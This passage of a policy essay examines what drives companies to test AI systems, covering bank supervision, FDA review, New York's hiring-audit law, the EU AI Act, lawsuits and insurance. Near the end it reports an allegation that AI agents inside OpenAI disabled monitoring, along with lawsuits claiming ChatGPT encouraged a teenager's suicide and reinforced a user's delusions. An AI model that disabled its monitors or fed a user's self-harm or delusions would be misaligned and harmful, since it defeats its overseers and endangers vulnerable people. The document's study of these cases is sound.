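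Bank supervision faces political pressure both to loosen and to stay strict. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, has asked for comments on how its technology examinations could focus on significant risks without discouraging controlled experiments. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three agencies to withdraw changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers. If those powers shrink, banks will have less reason to prepare good answers to examiners' questions about AI.

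### Medical AI

US medical device law requires the maker to submit evidence that a product is safe and effective for its intended use, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews before the product can be sold. A company that fails the review can't lawfully sell the product for that use, which is usually a much bigger loss than a fine. The FDA publishes a summary of what it authorised, so hospitals can also learn something from the review.

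But FDA authorisation doesn't always mean that someone has tested the software on new patients. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorised AI devices and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them, or 43%. The FDA may have seen unpublished data on some of these, but hospitals can't use that data to choose between products.

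The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts from FDA review certain software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided that the clinician can independently check the basis for its recommendations. The FDA loosened its interpretation of this exemption in January 2026. Whether the triage model from the first section qualifies depends on how it works and what its maker claims for it. The maker therefore has an incentive to design or describe it in a way that avoids review.

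The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of what can go wrong. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA had not reviewed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

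They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. A perfect model scores 1 on this measure, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan. At the alert threshold the researchers used, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays.

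Epic objected that the study had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning the threshold could have caught more sepsis cases but raised more false alarms, or cut the alarms but missed more cases. It could not have changed the score of 0.63, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic later revised the model, so these figures apply to a past version. The study is still good evidence that a developer's results may not carry over to another hospital, and that hundreds of customers can buy a model without anyone publishing an independent test of it.

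Hospitals now say they do more of this testing themselves. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their health record software supplier. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. A later brief from the federal health IT office reported 2024 figures of about 80% for accuracy and about 75% for bias.

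These are hospitals' own reports, and they don't show how demanding the tests were. Hospitals with higher operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test. This suggests that money and skilled staff matter as well as motive. A poor hospital that buys the same model as a rich one may have to rely on the vendor's figures, even though its patients may differ more from those in the vendor's data.

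### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is much less demanding. It requires an annual bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use to screen job candidates or decide promotions. The employer must hire an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

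The central metric is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 80 of the 200 men it screens (40%) and 60 of the 200 women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Auditors make the same calculation for race and ethnicity. A common rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with this law, though it might violate others.

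The impact ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job, or whether it treats older or disabled candidates fairly. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists demographic coverage, the reliability of the data and the impact ratio itself among the areas that need attention. Both authors work for Eticas, which sells bias audits and built software to automate compliance with the law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same tool quite differently and both call the result a bias audit.

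#### How many employers published audits

Few employers published audits or notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

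The researchers don't claim that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters read a tool's scores alongside a CV can decide that the law doesn't apply. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the study, said that employers had "almost unlimited discretion" over this, according to the accountants' society NYSSCPA.

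Some of the silent employers may not have used such tools. Others may have used them but decided the law didn't cover their tools, and some may have ignored the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation the researchers named "null compliance".

Discretion also affects which results become public. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that finds a ratio of 0.6 has good reason to stop using the tool, or to decide that the law never covered it, and then it has nothing to publish. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

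Job seekers got little from the law that should have helped them. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes in its summary, *New Research*, that applicants can't be expected to find or use the audits and notices.

#### Who reads the audits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that found the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to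 complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. The department had made little use of its own investigation procedures or the city's technology experts. Although the 17 violations are unproven, the large gap between the two counts suggests that the department would have missed many poor audits.

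All 32 companies had published something. An employer that published nothing was much less likely to attract attention, since the department rarely looked for violations on its own initiative. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 over a year. If an audit costs $20,000, an employer that cares only about money would buy one if it saw at least a 4% chance of paying the full year's fines. Many employers could reasonably have put the chance below that, because the complaints line loses three-quarters of test calls and the department seldom investigates.

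DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement and advises employers to prepare for it. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells AI audits, also see potential for it. Both firms gain if employers worry more. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why it gets so few complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller found. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. An employer that publishes a poor audit may now face more risk, while one that publishes nothing faces about the same risk as before.

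### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates high-risk AI systems much as older EU laws regulate lifts or toys. Before putting a system on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. These cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

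The Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. One is a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, biometric identification and the triage of emergency patients. The other is AI in products, such as machinery or medical devices, that are already subject to EU safety law, if that law requires an outside check.

For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system conforms and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. No outsider has to examine the system. Providers of biometric systems, however, need a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a national government) unless they fully apply harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law. For products, the existing safety law sets the procedure.

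The rules can be confusing in practice. A hiring tool that needs an independent bias audit in New York can be assessed by its own provider under the AI Act, although the provider must check far more than selection rates. A bank's credit-scoring model can also be self-assessed. The triage model is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which would point to self-assessment. But it is probably also medical software, and EU device law requires a notified body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

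The provider must keep the full technical file and show it to authorities on request. The public sees mainly basic information in an EU database. If a system fails, the provider has to fix it before selling it, and authorities can order companies to withdraw systems already in use. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies. These penalties are far heavier than New York's, but their effect will depend on how often authorities inspect the files.

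A forecast that counts every high-risk system as a sale for an outside auditor would therefore be far too high. Self-assessment can create work for consultants, lawyers and software sellers, and some providers will want an outside opinion before they sign the declaration. But the law guarantees customers only to notified bodies, and only for some products.

#### The 2026 delay

The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, and those for products from August 2027. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital rules, postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. When the European Commission proposed a delay in late 2025, one of its main reasons was that the harmonised standards were late, so companies would have had to show that they met the law before they knew exactly how.

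There is little direct evidence of how the delay affected demand for testing, but the incentives suggest that demand fell at least temporarily. The delay must have mattered to the audit providers who had told the DRCF that the AI Act was becoming more important to their customers.

Suppose a company had planned to spend €300,000 on preparing a hiring tool for August 2026. At an interest rate of 5%, waiting sixteen months saves it about €20,000 in interest. If there is a 30% chance that the final standards would force it to redo half the work, waiting saves another €45,000 on average. The company might also hope for a further delay or weaker rules. But a large company may need more than a year to prepare, and some customers will ask for evidence before the law requires it. The delay probably postponed much of the spending rather than removing it, but a specialist start-up that hired staff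 for August 2026 still has to pay them until the customers arrive.

The delay could also improve the tests that companies eventually buy, because a finished standard gives assessors a clearer metric than a general phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy". But companies learn from each postponement that dates can move, so they may prepare less for the next deadline.

### Why some duties produce better tests

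| | US banks | US medical devices | New York hiring tools | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty? | The bank, under non-binding guidance | The maker | The employer or employment agency | Mainly the provider |
| What do they test? | Design, predictions and later performance | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Compliance with requirements on data, accuracy, oversight and other matters |
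| Who examines the system? | Bank staff or outside validators | The maker tests, and the FDA reviews | An independent auditor | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body |
| Who sees the result? | Management and examiners | The FDA, with a public summary | The public, in summary | Authorities that ask for the file |
| What follows a bad result? | The bank adjusts or restricts the model | The maker can't sell the device | Nothing under this law | The provider must fix the system before selling it |

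The comparison suggests that independence and publication, which advocates of auditing often ask for, are not enough. New York required both and got little information. Banks often had their own employees do the testing and published nothing, yet they could find real faults in their models because they were testing for something that mattered to them.

How carefully a regulator reads the results makes a large difference. New York's department and the Comptroller looked at the same 32 companies, and the department found one problem while the Comptroller found at least 17. Auditors have a reason to do better work if they expect a careful review, but otherwise the cheapest audit that looks complete is enough. In the formula, a careful regulator raises q for firms with a poor test as well as for firms with none.

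The result also needs to have consequences. A medical device maker that can't show the FDA enough evidence can't sell the device in the US. Local Law 144 requires nothing further of a New York employer whose audit shows a very poor impact ratio, so it penalizes a missing audit but not a biased tool. But a company that will suffer for a bad result has more reason to choose easy cases or a lenient tester, so strong penalties make it more important for somebody to check the test itself.

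A clear metric helps only if it measures the right thing. Loan defaults are a good metric for a bank because they are close to what the bank cares about. The impact ratio is just as easy to calculate, but it measures only one kind of unfairness, not whether the tool works. For generative AI in banks, supervisors ask broad and sensible questions, but there is no agreed metric for judging whether the answers are good enough.

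Finally, companies can often decide for themselves whether the duty applies. Employers in New York can decide that their tools aren't covered. American software makers can design or describe their products to fit the exemption for clinical decision support. Under the revised guidance, a bank can classify a model as immaterial and do little more than monitor it. An EU provider can conclude that a system on the list of sensitive uses poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task, though the provider must document its reasoning. Some discretion is unavoidable because no regulator can inspect every system. But if a company can exempt itself without telling anyone, the regulator doesn't know which companies to check, and heavier fines won't help much.

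### The case for minimal duties

There is a reasonable case for starting with a weak rule. Auditors need customers to practise on. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits done under Local Law 144, identified good practices and worked out where the required metrics fell short. They wrote up the results partly to help other cities and states write better laws. The Comptroller could find 17 potential violations only because companies had published documents to examine. Legislators also learned from the low count in *Null Compliance* that a law shouldn't let employers decide privately whether it covers them.

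Banking has a longer record: after fifteen years of guidance, banks have lists of their models, written records and staff whose job is to question other people's work. When examiners began to ask about generative AI in 2026, they relied on existing rules about models and vendors. A bank that already keeps an inventory can add a chatbot to it with fairly little work, while a company without one first has to find out which AI systems it uses.

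But weak testing requirements can also build the wrong skills. Sellers learn to produce the required document at the lowest price, and software lowers that price further. This is useful if the document contains what people need to know, but otherwise it mainly makes looking responsible cheaper. A weak rule can also create a group of sellers and compliance staff who know the existing test well and have little interest in a harder one. An audit that readers trust too much may be worse than no audit, as with the uninformative certificates discussed earlier.

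The argument for starting small therefore depends on someone using the lessons of the first version. New York's records show fairly clearly what to change, but its department has declined to look for violations without a complaint. The American bank supervisors had much more experience, and in 2026 they used it to ask less of banks. They may have removed a good deal of wasted effort, but they relaxed the rules for the models they understood best and left generative AI without binding standards of its own. The amount of testing for the newest systems now depends largely on what each bank thinks its examiners will ask.

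## Lawsuits as a reason to test and a reason not to

A regulator can fine a company for skipping a test even if no one has been hurt yet. A lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and the company pays only if the victim can prove what the law requires. What victims must prove affects how much testing a company buys and what kind.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under the law of negligence, a company pays for a harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A precaution is due when

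B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the loss. If P is read as the fall in that probability, this is the earlier condition for a test to be worth having for society.

Suppose that testing a chatbot and fixing its faults costs $60,000 and cuts the chance of a $5 million injury from 3% to 1%. The expected harm avoided (P × L) is 2% × $5 million, or $100,000, which is more than the $60,000 cost, so a careful company would test. A company that doesn't test can expect to pay $150,000 in damages (3% × $5 million), if victims always sue and win. A company that does test has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing even if the injury happens anyway. Testing is therefore worth $150,000 to the company, more than the $100,000 it is worth to society.

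Courts rarely have such exact figures, so a record of testing serves mainly as evidence of care. A cautious company might pay as much as $120,000 for the test, more than the formula requires, because it can't be sure how a judge or jury would apply the formula.

Under strict product liability, by contrast, the company pays if a defect in its product causes harm, however careful it was. Testing still cuts its expected damages from $150,000 to $50,000, but a record of testing is no general defence. Strict liability therefore encourages a company to test to find defects it can fix, and a report that leads to no fixes doesn't help the company. In a negligence case the same report might impress a jury, so the company also has a reason to test to show that it was careful. The difference is smaller in the United States, where many courts judge a design by whether a safer one was available at reasonable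 cost.

In practice, many victims never sue or can't prove their case, so both rules create less demand than these sums suggest.

### Who has to pay

A company that fears lawsuits also needs to know whether it, its supplier or its customer would have to pay. Courts have only begun to decide this for AI.

The clearest ruling so far on whether a company is liable for its chatbot's errors involved a very small sum. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for bereaved travellers, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a company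 that puts a chatbot on its own website would struggle to argue that the same reasoning doesn't apply to it. Avoiding one such claim wouldn't cover the cost of a test, but a hundred a year would cost the airline about C$81,000.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the supplier of an AI system can be liable for decisions its customers make with it. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said employers using its screening tools had rejected him between 80 and 100 times. The judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a tool disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it.

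In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she mostly rejected Workday's latest attempt to have the case dismissed, but she did not rule on the merits, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire* from the law firm Duane Morris. On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the age group and refuse the nationwide classes the applicants want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026). No court has found that the tools discriminate.

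Workday describes itself as a vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. If the courts accept that argument, employers carry the risk and have the reason to test. If they reject it, Workday has a reason to test on behalf of the more than 11,500 organisations that it says use its software, which would probably be cheaper than each of them testing it separately. Workday already cites its testing in its defence, telling ITPro in *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups.

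#### False statements about outsiders

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is suing Google for defamation. The company says customers cancelled contracts after reading a false statement, generated by Google's AI, that the company had settled a case with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. Bensinger, in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*, counted at least six American defamation suits over AI output in two years. No court seems to have published a ruling yet on whether Google is liable to Wolf River.

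Rulings in similar cases have differed. A Georgia court dismissed a radio host's claim against OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false statement had not believed it. In September 2026 a federal judge let part of James Keene's case against Google proceed. Keene alleges that Google's AI summaries continued to contain false claims about him long after he complained (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). A Munich court ruled against Google over summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, a decision Google contests (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).

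Wolf River did not need to be a customer of Google's AI to bring its claim, so defamation law gives at least some outsiders a way to make developers pay. It may also create demand for tests of whether a correction worked. A company that has received a complaint has good reason to run one, because repeating a falsehood after a warning looks much worse in court.

#### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

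In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that encouraged their son to kill himself, and that the company failed to warn of known dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It argues that Raine misused the chatbot and broke its terms of service (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

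Many similar suits have followed, including three that the campaigning law group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October. Two cases concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. His mother's estate is suing as well as his own, so the courts may have to decide what a developer owes to people harmed by a user. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed his estate's case to continue alongside his mother's, which a state court has grouped with about a dozen others. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* shows that the ruling was procedural. In November KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

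#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face was a foreseeable result. The state calls this a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

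Unlike the others, this suit is brought by a state on the public's behalf, so nobody has to show that a product injured its user. An order to change practices could also restrain a company that couldn't pay damages. A developer might respond to the suit by buying more secure test environments and closer monitoring, or by running fewer tests of dangerous abilities. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta blaming a culture that puts growth and speed before safety, which suggests that he wants the first response.

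### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) settles several of these questions in advance. It treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The previous rules still cover products put on the market before that date.

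The directive imposes strict liability. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. Any injured person can claim, even if they didn't buy the product, and a company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability. A court may reduce the damages if the victim was partly at fault.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used for work. A family whose child died after using a chatbot could therefore bring a claim like the Raines'. A rejected job applicant, an overcharged passenger or a defamed solar company would generally have to sue under another law.

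#### Disclosure of evidence

Mondaq's *Defective by design* points out that claims over complex technology have long failed because victims usually know much less about a product than its maker does. The directive addresses this by requiring makers to disclose evidence. Suppose a patient is harmed after the triage model from the first section ranks them too low. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the maker must hand over the relevant evidence it has, which could include its test results. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can keep trade secrets confidential.

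If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the model was defective. It does the same if the claimant shows that the model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty can also get a presumption by showing that a defect is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

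#### Faults nobody could have found

The maker has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. The standard is objective, so a maker can't excuse itself by saying that it never looked. But the defence could discourage developers from inventing new tests. A developer that publishes a way to detect some hidden fault adds to scientific knowledge, which makes it harder for that developer and its rivals to claim that nobody could have found the fault. This adds to an existing disincentive, because the benefits of new tests already go largely to others.

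Makers also remain responsible for defects caused by software updates they control, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. This gives them a reason to monitor products after release, which assurers say is the service clients request least.

### Why a company may prefer not to look

A company with a duty to disclose evidence can't disclose the results of a test that nobody ran. If it does test and finds a fault, it has to either fix the fault or leave proof that it knew about it.

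Suppose a company's engineers are almost sure that its chatbot has a fault, but nobody has tested for it. The fault has a 2% chance of causing $20 million of harm, an expected loss of $400,000. A test would cost $50,000 and a fix $300,000, so testing and fixing would leave society $50,000 better off.

If nobody tests, the victims have a 30% chance of winning in court, and the company can expect to pay $120,000. If the company tests and ignores the result, the victims can show that it knew about the problem, which raises their chance of winning to 90% and the expected payment to $360,000. The company would then rather spend $300,000 on the fix. Testing therefore leads it to spend $350,000 on the test and the fix, compared with an expected $120,000 without testing, so a company that cares only about money won't test.

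A company is most tempted to skip testing when the fix is expensive and it doubts that anyone could prove the fault without its help. The temptation disappears if the fault costs $10,000 to fix, because testing and fixing it would then cost only $60,000 in total.

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have used the company's own records in this way. The Raines' complaint, as Orlins describes it in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. The family argues from this that OpenAI knew of the danger. But a company that keeps no records also loses evidence that might clear it. OpenAI relies on records too when it says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times.

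Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and its published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that disclosing such findings is risky. But withholding information is risky too. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries by answering subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages.

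### What happened to reports on cyberattacks

The best evidence on how companies handle this problem comes from cybersecurity. American law lets a company withhold some material from the people who sue it. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers material a company or its lawyers prepare for an expected lawsuit. If lawyers hire the investigators after a hack, the findings may qualify for one or both.

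*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. At least two of the three researchers took part in each interview, and one took notes instead of recording because recording made people uncomfortable. They later asked the participants to check their findings, and coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

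None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. Many said that recent court decisions had made them less sure they could keep such reports confidential. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to list everything the client had done wrong. Lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations, because if investigators propose nine improvements and the client makes three, a later victim can point to the other six.

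Lawyers also controlled who could talk to whom, and some preferred to hire investigators who didn't know the client's network, because a court would be less likely to treat their work as ordinary business. Investigators said this slowed them down. Without a written report, technical staff had no document to support a request for a bigger security budget, and insurers found it harder to learn which defences work. Companies that had behaved well were more likely to get a written report, so the reports that exist give too favourable a picture.

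#### How far the comparison holds

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't show how common these practices are. Some interviewees also had a financial interest in their answers, since investigators make money from writing reports and lawyers from keeping information confidential.

Schwarcz and colleagues found that legal risk had little effect on security testing done before a breach. Courts rarely protect such tests from disclosure, and some lawyers toned down alarming findings or left reports in draft. But most interviewees thought that companies tested anyway because the benefits far outweighed the legal risk. This suggests that lawyers will distort investigations of AI accidents more than tests done before release.

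There are two reasons to expect a stronger effect on AI tests. First, a hacked company usually suffers much of the damage itself, so it has its own reasons to find weaknesses, whereas an AI developer may bear little of the harm to outsiders. Second, one lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that a security assessment is very unlikely to identify the weakness that later causes an incident, but a test that finds a chatbot with millions of users giving dangerous replies to suicidal teenagers could easily identify the fault behind a later lawsuit.

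Not every AI company follows the lawyers' strategy. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face breach, and also commissioned and published an independent one. Few of the hacked companies discussed in the interviews seem to have done anything comparable, though most also faced less public attention.

### Protecting companies that test

One remedy is to make test results confidential, so that companies can look for faults without creating evidence against themselves. In the example of the suspected fault, the victims' chance of winning would stay at 30% even after the company had found the fault. But the company would then expect to pay only $120,000 if it left the fault alone. Without the threat of disclosure, it would have no financial reason to spend $300,000 on the fix.

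Schwarcz and colleagues try to separate the two effects. They would protect investigations after a breach, including internal discussions and reports that a company shares with its insurer or regulator. In return, companies would have to disclose standard facts about what happened. They would not protect tests done before a breach, because victims and regulators need them to judge whether the company took care. A similar rule for AI could protect engineers' candid discussion of an accident while giving victims the system logs and the earlier test results.

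Another remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some or all liability if it meets a condition, such as passing an audit. Some American bills on independent verification offer developers such protection. A safe harbour would create demand for audits at once and could reassure careful companies that one accident won't ruin them.

A safe harbour rewards a company for having the certificate, whether or not it took care. Suppose a $30,000 audit gives full protection but doesn't check for the suspected fault. The company buys the audit, saves $90,000 compared with doing nothing, and leaves the fault in place. Even if an engineer later confirms the fault by accident, the company has no financial reason to fix it. A demanding audit would reduce this problem, provided companies couldn't choose a more lenient auditor.

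A presumption of care is a weaker protection. The court assumes that an audited company was careful, but the victim can still prove otherwise, for instance by showing that the company knew about a fault and ignored it. This preserves the incentive to fix known faults but does less to encourage a company to look for faults beyond what the audit requires.

A duty to test can remove the advantage of not testing. If a court treated the failure to run a standard test as strong evidence of carelessness, the victims' chance of winning against the company that never tested might rise from 30% to 90%. Not testing would then cost the company an expected $360,000, slightly more than the $350,000 for testing and fixing. However, the duty works only where a good standard test exists. New York's bias audits show how little a company may learn from a required test, and many of the worst risks from frontier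 models have no agreed test.

Of these remedies, a duty to test combined with access to the results seems the most promising for well-understood harms. The EU directive comes fairly close to this. Courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule, and meeting the rules is not a general defence, so a certificate alone doesn't protect the company. But many of those rules would have to come from the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which have been postponed.

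## Insurers as buyers of AI tests

A company that fears lawsuits can buy insurance against them. The insurer then bears much of the loss, so the company has less reason to prevent it. But the insurer can lose money if the company tests its AI systems poorly, and it can ask for evidence of that testing before it agrees to cover them.

### Boilers, and how the loop works

The classic example is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. The company sold inspection and insurance together. Before it covered a boiler, an inspector looked for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves. The company then set a price, and could refuse cover until the owner made repairs. If an insured boiler exploded, the company paid. It also kept records of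 defects and explosions, which taught its inspectors what to look for.

An AI insurer can follow the same four steps: test the system or require a test, set the price and conditions, pay claims, and revise the criteria. Setting the price and conditions affects the policyholder's incentives most. Suppose a company's AI customer-service agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million claim. Testing and fixing it costs $60,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. Without insurance, the company would test, because doing so reduces its expected losses by $100,000 a year.

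Suppose the company now buys full insurance for $240,000, which is the expected loss of $200,000 plus 20% for the insurer's costs and profit. If the price is the same whether or not the company tests, testing saves it nothing and it stops, a problem known as moral hazard. A deductible, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays, helps a little, but a $1 million deductible makes the test worth only $10,000 to the company. If the insurer instead charges tested companies $120,000, the company saves $120,000 on insurance by spending $60,000 on the test, so it tests again.

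The fourth step can improve safety for everyone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Closed Claims Project, which used insurers' records of malpractice claims to develop safer practices for anaesthetists. Premiums fell and more insurance became available.

Boilers suited this arrangement unusually well. An inspector could see most of the dangerous faults, a boiler changed slowly between visits, and an explosion usually wrecked the owner's property as well as hurting bystanders. Insurers also had help from the law. Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people, and American mechanical engineers published a national code in 1915. It is therefore hard to say how much insurers contributed to the later improvement. It is also hard to say how much they contributed to another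 of Trout and colleagues' examples, the halving of American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Insurers' safety engineers helped, but only after states had clarified employers' liability and required employers to buy insurance.

### Insurers leave AI out of general policies

Most insurance that now covers AI losses was not written to do so. An older policy may neither explicitly include nor exclude harm caused by chatbots. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026.

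That estimate comes from people with something to sell, several of whom, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Their co-authors include academics and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon, though contributors and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. The exact percentage is therefore doubtful, but few in the industry seem to dispute that silent cover is common.

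Silent cover does the least to encourage testing. It works like the flat price in the example, except that the insurer hasn't priced the risk. The company is protected without anyone having asked how its AI system performs.

Insurers have begun to close this gap with exclusions. Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays if they injure someone, damage property, or commit certain other wrongs such as defaming a rival in an advertisement. Many insurers use standard forms from the data company Verisk, which introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. National Law Review describes three of them:

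| Form | What it removes from cover when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and completed work |

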